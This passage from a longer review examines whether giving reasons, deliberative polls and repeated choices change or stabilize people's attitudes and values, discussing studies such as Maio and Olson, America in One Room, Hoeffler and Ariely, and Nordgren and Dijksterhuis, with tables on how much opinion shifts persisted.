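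Tesser and Cowan's students provide more direct evidence that a measurement can change what it measures. They reported that writing down their thoughts had changed their feelings about the person described, and those who had been distracted reported more change than those who had already spent time thinking. Researchers therefore can't treat a long questionnaire as a neutral baseline. If answering it prompts everyone to reflect, the difference between the groups will understate the effect of reflection.

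### A failure to find the earlier effects

In *Effects of introspection on meta and structural attitude bases*, a master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, Vaughan-Johnston (2016) studied how introspection changes attitudes. In two studies, undergraduates thought about why they held an attitude, thought about how they felt, or did neither. They then read a persuasive passage that appealed either to emotion or to beliefs. Before and after the introspection task, and again after the passage, Vaughan-Johnston measured the students' attitudes, the feelings and beliefs behind them, and what the students thought their attitudes were based on.

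The thesis compared two explanations. The first is that asking people why gives them a new and lopsided set of beliefs about the thing, as in the story of the Monet and the haystack. The second is that asking why makes existing beliefs count for more, while asking how makes feelings count for more. The results supported neither explanation, and the effects that earlier researchers had reported did not appear.

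In the poster study, Wilson and colleagues asked for ratings only after the women had written their reasons, whereas Vaughan-Johnston first questioned everyone about their attitudes, feelings and beliefs. This difference could matter, because if detailed questions prompt reflection, the students in the control group had already done some. But it is at least as likely that the original effects are smaller or more fragile than they seemed, given how few people took part in the early experiments. The result should lower our confidence in the explanations as well as the effects, because the later studies measured the steps that supposedly produce the effects and found no sign of them.

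### Values held without reasons

Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that people have few reasons ready for their values because values are cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. Someone who has never heard anyone argue against helpfulness, for example, has not needed an argument for it. Values might still seem harder to move than tastes in posters, since people hold them for years and, as Gregory Maio noted in a 2002 lecture, *Values*, feel strongly about the ones behind their political positions.

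If this is right, asking people for reasons should affect their values much as it affected the political views of people who knew little about politics. Maio and Olson tested this in three experiments. Participants rated the importance of a set of values. Some then wrote why each value was important or unimportant to them, while controls wrote why they liked or disliked various drinks. Everyone then rated the values again.

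The values came from a group that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls self-transcendence. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) explain that Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, with values that share aims next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Self-transcendence combines concern for people close to us with concern for everyone else, and sits opposite the pursuit of power and personal success.

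In the first experiment, with 77 students, giving reasons changed the value ratings. Maio and Olson argue that we should expect this only if people lack support for their values. That claim is too strong based on this experiment alone, because someone with plenty of reasons on both sides might also change her mind after listing a few. The second experiment, with 138 students, provides better evidence, because giving reasons changed people's values only when the researchers had not supplied them with supporting arguments beforehand.

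In the third study, of 144 students, the change appeared across a range of personalities. The ratings given after reflection were also worse than the earlier ones at predicting attitudes on related issues, but only among students who habitually adjust their behaviour to fit the situation. By this standard, the answers these students gave before reflection were more useful, though predicting a person's other attitudes is only one test of which answer is really hers.

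These results suggest that values are less settled than people's strong feelings about them imply. They don't show that an afternoon of reflection can replace one set of values with another, since someone might lower her rating of helpfulness a little and still rank it above nearly everything else.

### Reasons as a defence

Having reasons can also make a value harder to shift. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) borrowed the idea of inoculation, in which a mild challenge prepares people for a stronger one. In their first experiment, some of the 75 students built a case for equality, others dealt with arguments against it, and a third group did neither. All then read an essay attacking equality. Both prepared groups were less persuaded than the third and, according to Russo and colleagues, rated equality more important afterwards by 0.57 standard deviations.

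The second experiment, with 70 students, compared answering arguments against equality with reading arguments on the subject. Each helped students resist the hostile essay, and doing both helped most. The students who had prepared came up with more objections to the essay, which seems to be how the preparation protected them.

Together with Maio and Olson's findings, this suggests that thinking about a value for the first time can unsettle it, and that the reasons people produce can then make it more stable. That would be real stabilization, but resisting one hostile essay doesn't show that someone would give the same answer a month later in ordinary life. The students in Bernard and colleagues' experiments were preparing to defend equality, so their reasons were bound to favour it. Someone who had spent the same time building a case against equality might have become just as hard to persuade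 in the other direction.

Reasons may also affect what people do. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) found that people behaved in a more egalitarian way after considering reasons for equality than after only being reminded of it.

### Pushing a value and asking why

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, from 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019, that tried to change people's values. Most participants were students, and most of the experiments aimed to make people care more about others. Values generally changed, and where the articles reported the size of the change, it was small to medium. Russo and colleagues warn that researchers may have left unsuccessful experiments unpublished, so the true average change could be smaller.

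By far the largest effects came from a simulation of life in space, in which four people lived in a sealed facility for 180 days. Their concern for people close to them rose by about two standard deviations, and their concern for the wider world fell by about the same amount. Russo and colleagues suggest that adapting to a new environment may therefore be the most effective way to change values, but this is a guess at best because the study had only four people and no comparison group.

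Only two of the 25 experiments can show whether changes lasted. For one of them, reported in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (2014), Arieli, Grant and Sagiv designed a 30-minute exercise to increase benevolence, the motivation to help and care for others. As Russo and colleagues describe it, students read scientific evidence about the benefits of focusing on others, ticked off helpful things they had done, and wrote about a time when they had helped someone. Then they wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. The control group did similar tasks about whether personality can change.

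Across three experiments with 142 students, the exercise raised the importance students gave to benevolence. In the second, it also made them more willing to volunteer. In the third, Russo and colleagues still detected the effect four weeks later, at 0.43 standard deviations. This follow-up was much longer than the one in the job experiment, and the result is good evidence that a short exercise can change a stated value for a month.

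The 0.43 is about four-fifths of the 0.53 that Russo and colleagues give for the immediate effect, but the share of the shift that persisted could be anything from a small part to all of it. The two figures come from different students, as those in the third experiment rated their values only before the exercise and four weeks later. Either figure could also easily be off by about 0.3, because there were only 29 students in each group at four weeks and 18 in each group in the experiment that measured the immediate effect.

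In the other follow-up, by Hirose in Japan, participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each value on a list. They rated the values as more important straight afterwards, but three months later the increase remained for only three: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that political rhetoric in Japan at the time may have reinforced the last two.

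The exercises in the review ask people to do very different things. Arieli and colleagues' students had to argue for benevolence whether or not they believed in it. In another experiment, 175 British students compared their own ranking of values with an invented ranking by their peers, then wrote about why those peers might prize the top value. That value became more important to the students, and opposing values became less important. Maio and Olson left the answer open by asking why a value was important *or unimportant*, but the British exercise took the value's importance for granted.

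The planted-thoughts experiment shows why this wording matters. If people infer their attitudes from the reasons they have just produced, asking for reasons on one side should move them to that side. A change in the intended direction is then evidence that the exercise persuades people, but it doesn't show whether they discovered anything about themselves. An open question avoids this problem, although it can still favour whatever is easiest to put into words.

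The four-week result therefore can't be generalized to open questions. It comes from an exercise that pushed people towards a named value, and none of the reviewed experiments in which people were only asked for their reasons included a follow-up to test whether the change lasted.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, classify even the open exercises as directive, because the researchers chose which values participants would analyze. This seems right, since naming a value steers people toward examining that part of their outlook, though it doesn't determine whether they will rate the value higher or lower. But leaving values unnamed may not be enough to avoid influencing people. In the paper's experiment, conversations with chatbots that had no instructions to promote any value still briefly shifted people's priorities.

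## 1994 to 2026: deliberative polls and how long their opinion changes last

Most people in the experiments described so far reflected alone, often for only a few minutes. Participants in a deliberative poll spend a weekend on an issue. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, brief them on both sides of the issue, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin conceived the method in 1988. In some of these polls, researchers went back to participants months later and compared them with people who had stayed at home, to see how much of the change in their opinions had lasted.

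### What a deliberative poll is meant to reveal

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the usual steps:

1. Researchers survey a random sample before anyone has seen any materials.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views has checked it for balance and accuracy.
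3. Participants gather, usually for a long weekend, and researchers randomly assign them to small groups with moderators.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
5. Everyone answers the original questionnaire again, in confidence.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions. Unlike members of a citizens' jury, those who join the discussions don't try to reach a joint decision, so they have less reason to go along with the majority.

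Fishkin claims that a deliberative poll shows what people would think if they had good conditions for thinking, while an ordinary poll shows what they think now. He observes that one person's opinion among millions hardly affects policy, so most people have little reason to study an issue, though they will still answer a pollster's question about it. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, cites Philip Converse's finding that when people were asked the same question two years apart, a small share seemed to have fixed views and most of the rest seemed to answer at random.

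In the earlier model of shift and noise, Converse's respondents gave answers that were mostly noise. If that is the problem, we might expect deliberation to make people's answers steadier. Fishkin's claim doesn't strictly require this, because what someone would think under good conditions can differ from what she will think next year under ordinary ones. But it is a natural hope, and it matters to anyone who wants to record a person's views and use them later.

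### Manchester, 1994

The first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, was about crime. Interviewers surveyed 869 people in Britain, and 301 of them attended the weekend event in return for £50 and their expenses. They spent about five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and members of parliament.

Average opinion changed on 35 of 52 questions, mostly in a less punitive direction. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while support for a suspect's right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. The Independent, which co-sponsored the event, reported in *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* that the share who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%.

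Luskin and colleagues claim only that participants ended the weekend looking more like ideal citizens than before, a weaker claim than the phrase "real opinions" suggests. They point out that a couple of days of discussion cannot make up for a lifetime of inattention.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Average support for the death penalty barely moved, from 3.80 to 3.79, but only 58% of participants gave exactly the same answer both times. On the presumption of innocence, only 45% did. Luskin and colleagues count these changes as a sign that deliberation worked, but the Manchester poll had no control group, so that's hard to accept. If many people's answers are close to random, as Converse's work suggests, many of them would have changed without any deliberation.

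The evidence on learning is better. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. On four of five policy topics, participants who scored higher on the final factual questions had moved further in the direction the whole sample moved. Someone with a perfect score moved about 7 to 10% of the scale further than someone who got everything wrong. Random answering alone would not produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that learning changed anyone's mind, since attentive people may both learn more and respond more to whatever the speakers happen to emphasize.

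Luskin and colleagues also report that eight later polls on electricity supply in the United States had broadly the same results, despite different participants and largely different experts. If the outcome had depended on a charismatic speaker or a forceful participant, the results should have varied more between polls. However, all eight polls used the same procedure and nearly identical questionnaires, so they don't show that there is only one way to fill the gaps in people's preferences. Another sensible procedure might have produced different results.

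### Whether opinions become better organized

Deliberation might make opinions fit together better even if it doesn't make them last. Christian List and colleagues, including Luskin and Fishkin, tested one version of this idea in 2013.

Suppose three voters are choosing between a low, a medium and a high prison budget. Ann ranks them low, medium, high. Bob ranks them medium, high, low. Cat ranks them high, low, medium. Two of the three prefer low to medium, two prefer medium to high, and two prefer high to low, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This happens because Cat prefers both extremes to the middle. If every voter had a favourite budget and liked the others less the further they were above or below it, there could be no cycle. List and colleagues found that participants' rankings came closer to this pattern after deliberation, especially on issues that had received less public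 attention.

In *A different take on the deliberative poll*, Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005) asked instead whether people's attitudes on related questions became more closely connected. For example, someone who wants fewer people in prison might also be expected to want shorter sentences. Their results were more mixed, with closer connections on some topics but no general improvement.

The two findings are compatible. A weekend of discussion can teach people that prison budgets run from low to high, giving them a shared way to arrange the options, without linking their views on prisons to their views on policing. Both studies measured consistency when the event ended, and neither shows whether the better-organized opinions lasted. In the job-offer experiment, the gain in consistency did not last.

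### America in One Room

The most informative follow-up comes from a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. They discussed immigration, the economy, the environment, health care and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Another 844 voters served as controls.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of these, the parties were extremely far apart, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of the scale and most of each party leaned towards its own end. The weekend brought the parties' averages closer on 20 of the 26. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83%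 to 59%. The control group hardly changed.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). They calculated this score before the weekend, just after the weekend, and in July 2020. The last column below shows the change that remained in July divided by the change over the weekend.

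| Issue | Before | Just after | July 2020 | Share of shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The shares are based on the paper's figures for average change, which compare the same people over time, so they can differ slightly from shares calculated from the rounded averages.

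The largest shifts had mostly disappeared by July. Participants moved more than a point to the left on immigration and a full point on foreign policy, then returned most of the way. On the environment, they ended up slightly to the right of where they had started. The overall score understates the weekend's effect because a move to the right on the economy partly cancelled out moves to the left on other issues.

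Almost all of the shift on health care remained, which looks like an exception. But the shift was only about a quarter of a point, so the share that remained is much less certain than the share for immigration. A pandemic had also begun in the meantime, which could have changed people's views on health care whether or not they had attended the event in Dallas.

The controls matter because the table measures all change from each participant's starting point, whatever caused it. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with controls, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to vanish. So even the 33% in the bottom row may have happened without deliberation. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, describes the remaining differences as significant compared with the control group, but the paper itself does not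 support this.

Some other effects did last. Ten months later, participants were more likely than controls to think their political opinions were worth listening to and to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They also followed the campaign more closely. Shortly before the 2020 election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points among controls.

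The whole difference should not be credited to deliberation. The controls started out 0.33 points more conservative on the policy score, a larger gap than the 0.27 points the weekend moved participants overall. They were also less educated on average. After adjusting for starting positions, party and other characteristics, Fishkin and colleagues traced an increase of about 2 percentage points in the probability of voting for Biden to the weekend's opinion changes, and about 5 points among people who had started near the middle. The weekend may also have affected votes in other ways. Still, it's odd that a shift in opinion should affect people's votes after the shift has disappeared. Perhaps the weekend changed something the policy questions didn't capture, or the two groups differed from the start in ways the adjustments missed.

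### Similar results elsewhere

A smaller poll in Hungary shows much the same pattern. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, followed up 90 people who had discussed unemployment and European integration in the Kaposvár district in June 2008. The share who thought benefits should go to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80% over the weekend, then fell to 59% a year later. The share who thought it was the government's duty to provide everyone with a job fell from 38% to 17%, then rose to 43%. The control group's answers to both questions were similar at the start and a year later.

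Other answers kept changing after the event. Support for a larger government role, even at the cost of higher taxes, rose from 28% to 34% during the event and to 42% afterward. Lengyel and colleagues count this as a lasting effect, but more than half of the increase came after the event. Opposition to encouraging foreign investment fell from 24% to 13%, then rose to 38%. The financial crisis of autumn 2008 is a plausible reason for both later changes. The controls are only a partial guide here because they had expressed interest in the event but did not attend.

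*How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?* (Hough and Park, 2002) concluded from the Manchester poll that people's attitudes to punishment can change when they learn more. A later experiment on the same subject randomly assigned people either to receive information and deliberate or to do neither. Those who deliberated changed their views on punishment and on alternatives to prison immediately afterwards. Nine months later, the changes had not lasted, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

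### Whether it matters that opinions revert

Fishkin and colleagues reply that reversion is no problem for a public consultation, which is meant to find out what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. Policymakers can take the result as a recommendation. Some reversion is expected afterwards, because memories fade, people go back to their usual friends and news sources, and new events bring up different considerations. But Fishkin and colleagues accept that reversion is a setback for the more ambitious hope of a more deliberative society.

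This seems right but incomplete. People don't usually consider a jury's verdict worthless just because the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later. A government that consults a sample of voters in September and legislates in October can use their considered judgment while they still hold it, and can examine their reasons.

The reply may not help someone whose values a system stores for later use. Suppose the woman near the wind farm rates it 7 after a weekend of discussion, but her rating is back to 5 a year later. A system that then acts on the 7 treats her as a stronger supporter than she is. In a consultation, the participants stand in for a public that mostly hasn't deliberated, and the result is a claim about what that public would think if it did. But a value record is supposed to represent an actual person, who may be able to object to how it is used.

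She might reasonably want her considered answer to count even after she has forgotten the reasons for it, but we can't find out whether she does by asking her to rate a wind farm. It also matters why she reverted. If participants in America in One Room moved back on immigration because they had forgotten what they learned in Dallas, we have more reason to treat their September answers as the informed ones. If they moved back because of things they learned in the spring of 2020, we have more reason to treat their July answers that way. We can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

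The voting data provide a rough test of whether answers from before or after deliberation are more useful to keep. In Fishkin and colleagues' models, participants' policy scores from just after the weekend were no better than their scores from before it at predicting whether they voted for Biden. The July scores predicted best, but they were also the closest to the election. Recording answers just after deliberation would therefore have brought no clear benefit for predicting how these people would vote a year later.

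Deliberation can also be informative when it changes no opinions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* quotes an argument that policymakers should apply a "deliberative discount" to opinions that people have never tested against the alternatives, and lift it if people still hold those opinions afterward. The idea is appealing for individuals too, because a view that someone keeps after a weekend of opposing arguments is probably not a passing impression. But it has to be applied to each person separately, because support for the death penalty held up on average over the Manchester weekend even though 42% of participants changed their answers.

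### Averages don't show whether individuals became steadier

Suppose three people answer 2, 5 and 8 one year and 5, 8 and 2 the next. The average is 5 both times, although everyone has changed their mind. In the earlier model, by contrast, a temporary push to everyone's answers moved the average but left the correlation unchanged.

To test whether deliberation stabilizes opinions, researchers would need to compare each participant's answers just after the event with that person's answers months later, and do the same for controls. If participants' answers changed less than controls' answers, that would be evidence of stabilization. No one seems to have published this comparison for a deliberative poll, although the data from America in One Room would allow it.

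The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much individual changes varied. Multiplying the standard error of an average change by the square root of the number of people gives the standard deviation of the individual changes. For the overall policy score, individual changes over the weekend had a standard deviation of about 1.07 points (0.047 × √522). Changes from before the weekend to July 2020 had a standard deviation of only about 0.78 (0.035 × √491).

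Participants' scores were typically closer to where they had started after ten months than after three days, and this was true of each of the five issues. If people's answers had simply been noisy, the two spreads should have been about equal, and if individuals had been drifting, the later spread should have been larger. So the weekend seems to have moved different people by different amounts, and much of that individual movement was undone along with the change in averages. This calculation still doesn't show whether participants became steadier than controls.

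*Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) examines how individual participants' opinions changed. In April 2009, 61 people in Idaho attended a one-day event about five energy options, such as nuclear power and renewables, and rated each from −5 to +5. Average ratings barely changed, except that support for nuclear power fell. But for some options, up to about 30% of participants changed their preferences substantially, both during the day and again over the following months. Hall and colleagues conclude that the event did not produce very durable attitudes.

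If deliberation had settled people's minds, we would expect fewer of them to change afterwards. But only 44 people completed the follow-up, which was a telephone interview instead of a written questionnaire. The analysis also included no controls, so people who hadn't attended might have changed even more.

Smets and Isernia compared individual participants with controls, using a deliberative poll held before the 2009 European Parliament elections. They found that existing political dispositions affected attitude change differently among people who deliberated than among those who didn't. This comparison helps explain who changes and why, but it doesn't measure whether participants gave steadier answers later.

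### Later polls and an automated moderator

Some later results look more durable. In a poll on democratic reform, more than 500 people discussed how the United States runs its elections, and researchers surveyed them again about three months later. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study reports the percentages below. The last column again shows the share of the weekend's change that remained.

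| Position | Before | Just after | Three months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions after prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters and counts | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |
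| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |

All of these changes remained significant compared with changes in the control group, which makes them better evidence of persistence than anything in the 2019 poll. But the study reports only the policy changes that passed this test, so the table shows the most durable changes, and the typical share for all the proposals discussed was probably lower.

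Three months is also much shorter than ten. If a shift shrank by the same proportion every month, one with 55% left after three months would have about 14% left after ten. That is close to what remained of the 2019 shifts on the economy and foreign policy. These results may therefore show an earlier stage of the same decline, so they don't establish that shifts on elections last longer than shifts on immigration.

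A national poll in July 2024 brought together over 400 first-time voters, with follow-up surveys before and after that year's election. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu reports "some persistent opinion changes" on subjects such as energy and social media. Her conference abstract gives no figures and mentions no control group, so it adds little evidence about how much of the change lasted.

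The democratic-reform poll took place by video on a platform that uses AI to help run the discussions. Fishkin's group had used the same platform in 2021 for a poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants in 104 small groups and 661 controls. The software manages a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have been quiet, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. Participants decide some matters by vote, such as whether they have covered both sides of a proposal. The software chairs a group discussion, unlike a chatbot that asks one person about her values.

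The automated format can clearly change opinions. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. The changes were significant compared with the control group on 22 of 27 questions where the parties were far apart. Participants rated the platform as highly as people in other polls had rated human moderators.

The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, about a year later. Their main findings concern voting, not whether the policy opinions had lasted. Participants who said climate was important to their vote were much more likely than other participants to want Democrats to control Congress, while among controls the importance of climate made little difference. There was no such contrast for crime or democracy, which participants hadn't discussed.

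The researchers take this to mean that deliberation helped people connect their priorities to their votes. But people reported how important climate was to them only after they had deliberated, so the participants who called it important a year later might be different kinds of people from the controls who did. In that case, comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation. Even if the researchers are right, someone can vote more in line with her priorities while her opinions on particular policies drift back.

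### What discussion adds to reflecting alone

A group can supply considerations that a person would not think of alone. In the earlier experiments, people who gave reasons were often swayed by whichever few came to mind first. A participant in a deliberative poll also hears the reasons of a dozen others, and random assignment makes it likely that some of them disagree with her. Someone is therefore more likely to challenge a one-sided set of reasons.

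Discussion also seems to change opinions more than information does. Fishkin and colleagues say that when researchers tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. But reading a briefing takes much less time than attending a weekend of meetings. To show that the larger change comes from talking with other people, researchers would need to compare discussion with an equally long period of solitary guided reflection.

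In Manchester, opinions within a group became more alike in only 53 of 100 combinations of group and topic, which suggests that people did not simply conform. Luskin and colleagues did find a modest pull toward the group's starting view. Being in the group with the highest starting average on a topic, rather than the lowest, moved a person by about 4% of the scale. *Deliberative Distortions?* extends the analysis to 2,601 combinations from 21 polls and finds no routine or strong tendency for groups to become uniform, become more extreme or adopt the views of their more advantaged members.

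That is reassuring about the small groups, but they all get the same briefing and hear the same experts, so comparing groups can't reveal a bias they all share. Hall and colleagues cite a study of a waste incineration proposal in which participants turned strongly against the plan, apparently because some expert speakers were more persuasive than others.

Discussion may also help explain why the changes fade. A participant in Dallas changes her mind among strangers who disagree politely and experts who answer her questions. She then returns to friends and news sources that supported her old view, whereas someone who reflects alone at home can stay in much the same surroundings. Participants in a discussion still have to put their reasons into words, so a consideration that nobody can express may get even less weight there than it would in private.

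## 1999 to 2022: whether practice, careful thought and second chances make choices more consistent

Giving reasons and discussing an issue both require people to put their preferences into words. But people also learn what they want by choosing something, living with it and choosing again. Consumer researchers and economists have tested whether this practice makes choices more consistent, whether thinking harder about each choice helps, and what people do when shown that two of their choices conflict.

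### Practice with hard choices

Hoeffler and Ariely wanted to watch preferences form from scratch, so they played 84 students unfamiliar, unpleasant noises that resembled an emergency broadcast alert. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points students earned for listening, and students expected the points to determine most of their pay.

The students first encountered the noises in one of four ways. Some only read descriptions of them, while others also heard them. A third group made easy choices between two noises that were equally loud and long, one of which earned more points. The rest made hard choices, such as whether to put up with a louder noise for more points. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises and listened to each one they picked. Afterward, they divided 100 points among the ten to show which they preferred.

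Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation each time a student's choice conflicted with her final ratings. Violations fell significantly over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had begun with hard choices. They think facing trade-offs had already settled those students' preferences. This is plausible, but their planned comparisons found no significant differences between the groups in total violations. The result for confidence is clearer. Students who had begun with easy choices felt surer of their later choices than students who had begun with hard ones but were no more consistent, which suggests that feeling sure of a preference is a poor sign that it has settled.

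In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens in the set. Their choices conflicted with their final ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would conflict about two-thirds of the time, so the students began barely better than chance and still had much room to improve by the end.

Using final ratings as the standard may also make practice look more effective than it is. Suppose a student's taste keeps changing steadily. Her last few choices will still match her final ratings better than her first few, because she made them closer to the time of those ratings. Asking her to rate the ovens again a week later would show whether her taste had stopped changing.

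Hoeffler and Ariely point out that practice can also change what people like, as when someone who began with light, sweet beers comes to prefer bitter ones. Her early answers are imprecise but right on average if practice only helps her judge her existing taste more precisely. If practice changes her taste, even careful early answers will eventually be wrong.

### Describing a preference too early

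*Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences* (Hauser, Dong and Ding, 2014) used more realistic products and a longer delay. Participants considered cars that varied on 53 aspects or mobile phones that varied on 22. They expressed their preferences by making choices, completing a structured procedure called Casemap and describing what they wanted in their own words. All three tasks had real stakes, and their order varied from person to person. One to three weeks later, participants said which cars or phones they would consider.

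People who first worked through challenging choices gave descriptions of their preferences that better predicted what they would later consider. Hauser and colleagues conclude that realistic decisions prompt people to reflect, and that preferences measured afterwards are more accurate and last longer. They also found signs that people who had to describe what they wanted before reflecting had more difficulty describing their preferences well later, even after a chance to reflect.

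People may be repeating their first answer even after making choices that contradict it. A driver who is first asked to describe her ideal car may say she wants good mileage and reliability because they sound sensible. In the choices that follow, she repeatedly accepts worse mileage for a higher seat. When asked again what she wants, she easily recalls her earlier answer and repeats it. Wilson's view that people's attitudes come to fit the reasons they have given would predict something similar. This explanation is a guess, but the effect is a concern for any system that begins by asking people to describe their values.

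The delay of up to three weeks makes this some of the better evidence that guided reflection can produce preferences that last. But it doesn't show that people discovered preferences they already had, since a newly formed liking for high seats could also last three weeks. The follow-up also asked what people would consider, so it measured how well one kind of answer predicted another, which is not quite the same as stability.

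### Thinking hard about each rating

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, tested what happens when people look for reasons before each rating, whereas Hauser and colleagues' participants reflected by making decisions. In five experiments, students rated the same things twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. In both sessions, the researchers told some students to think very hard about each item and come up with clear reasons for liking or disliking it, and told others to go with their first impression. They also mixed new items in with the repeated ones and put no numbers on the rating scale, which would have made it hard for students to reproduce their earlier answers from memory.

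The table shows the average gap between a student's two ratings of the same item in four of the experiments. The largest possible gap was 50, and smaller gaps mean greater consistency.

| Items rated | Students | Thought hard | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jelly beans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
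| Apartments with three features | same 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

A third group in the jelly bean experiment received no instructions about how to think. Their average gap was 3.44, close to that of the first-impression group. This suggests that thinking hard made ratings less consistent, not that first impressions made them unusually consistent. The apartment results suggest that thinking hard has this effect only when there is a lot to weigh up.

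In the fifth experiment, all 93 students thought carefully about Chinese characters. The average gap was 5.61 among those who judged only symmetry, 6.83 among those who thought about whatever they liked, and 7.25 among those who considered five attributes.

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis compare deliberation to a spotlight that lights up only part of an object at a time. If people focus on different parts on different occasions, they weigh those parts differently and their ratings change. They cite a 1996 study by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone in which people who thought about their reasons before rating faces weighed the features less consistently from one face to the next. For example, a hooked nose might count in a face's favour at one point and against it later.

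If noise alone caused the gaps, the average gap in the earlier model is proportional to the noise's standard deviation. An average gap of 7.85 instead of 5.83 would then mean about 80% more noise variance, which would lower the correlation in the original example from 0.5 to about 0.36.

This result warrants caution. In the first session, the students who thought hard spent only about one to three seconds longer on each item than those who went with their first impressions, so we can learn little from these experiments about the effects of an hour of reflection. They also thought hard in both sessions, so we can't tell how well a considered rating would match a later, casual one. And the evidence in every experiment was borderline, since differences as large as the main ones would arise by chance about 3% to 6% of the time. If the effect were real and the experiments were large enough to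 detect it reliably, at least one of them would probably have produced a much clearer result.

### The failure of unconscious thought theory

In 2006, the same two researchers had proposed a bolder idea called unconscious thought theory. According to this theory, the unconscious mind can process much more information than conscious thought, so someone facing a complicated choice should take in the facts, do something else for a while and then choose.

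*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard test. Participants see 12 facts about each of four cars, and the best car has the most good features. Some then think about the cars for three minutes while others do a word-search puzzle, and everyone picks a car. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the distracted participants picked the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated.

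Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the test with 399 students in Amsterdam, under the conditions supporters had identified as most favourable to the theory. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after doing the puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after the puzzle, which is not a reliable difference. For first choices alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. These first-choice results were almost eight times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had the kind of effect supporters' experiments implied.

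Nieuwenstein and colleagues also gathered 61 results from published experiments of this kind, including their own. Only studies with relatively small samples found a significant advantage for distraction, as we would expect if journals mostly published the small studies that found one by chance.

This is strong evidence against the claim that people choose better after a distraction. It also undermines Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's advice against deliberating over complex consumer decisions. They drew that advice from their consistency experiments, but they also cited the distraction studies to support it.

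But it doesn't test whether thinking hard makes ratings less consistent. Nieuwenstein and colleagues compared thinking with doing a puzzle, and measured whether people picked the option with the most good features. The five consistency experiments compared thinking hard with going on first impressions, and measured whether people gave the same rating twice. None of them is among the 61 results. The spotlight explanation also doesn't depend on a powerful unconscious, since attention could wander from feature to feature even if nothing useful happens outside it.

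The failure is still an indirect reason to doubt the consistency experiments, which had small samples and borderline results, like many of the studies that supported the theory. The experiments do support one another, since the same pattern appeared for characters, paintings, jelly beans and apartments. But the same two researchers reported all five, so they can't replace an independent replication. A convincing replication would need several hundred people and a delay of weeks.

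### Feelings and circular choices

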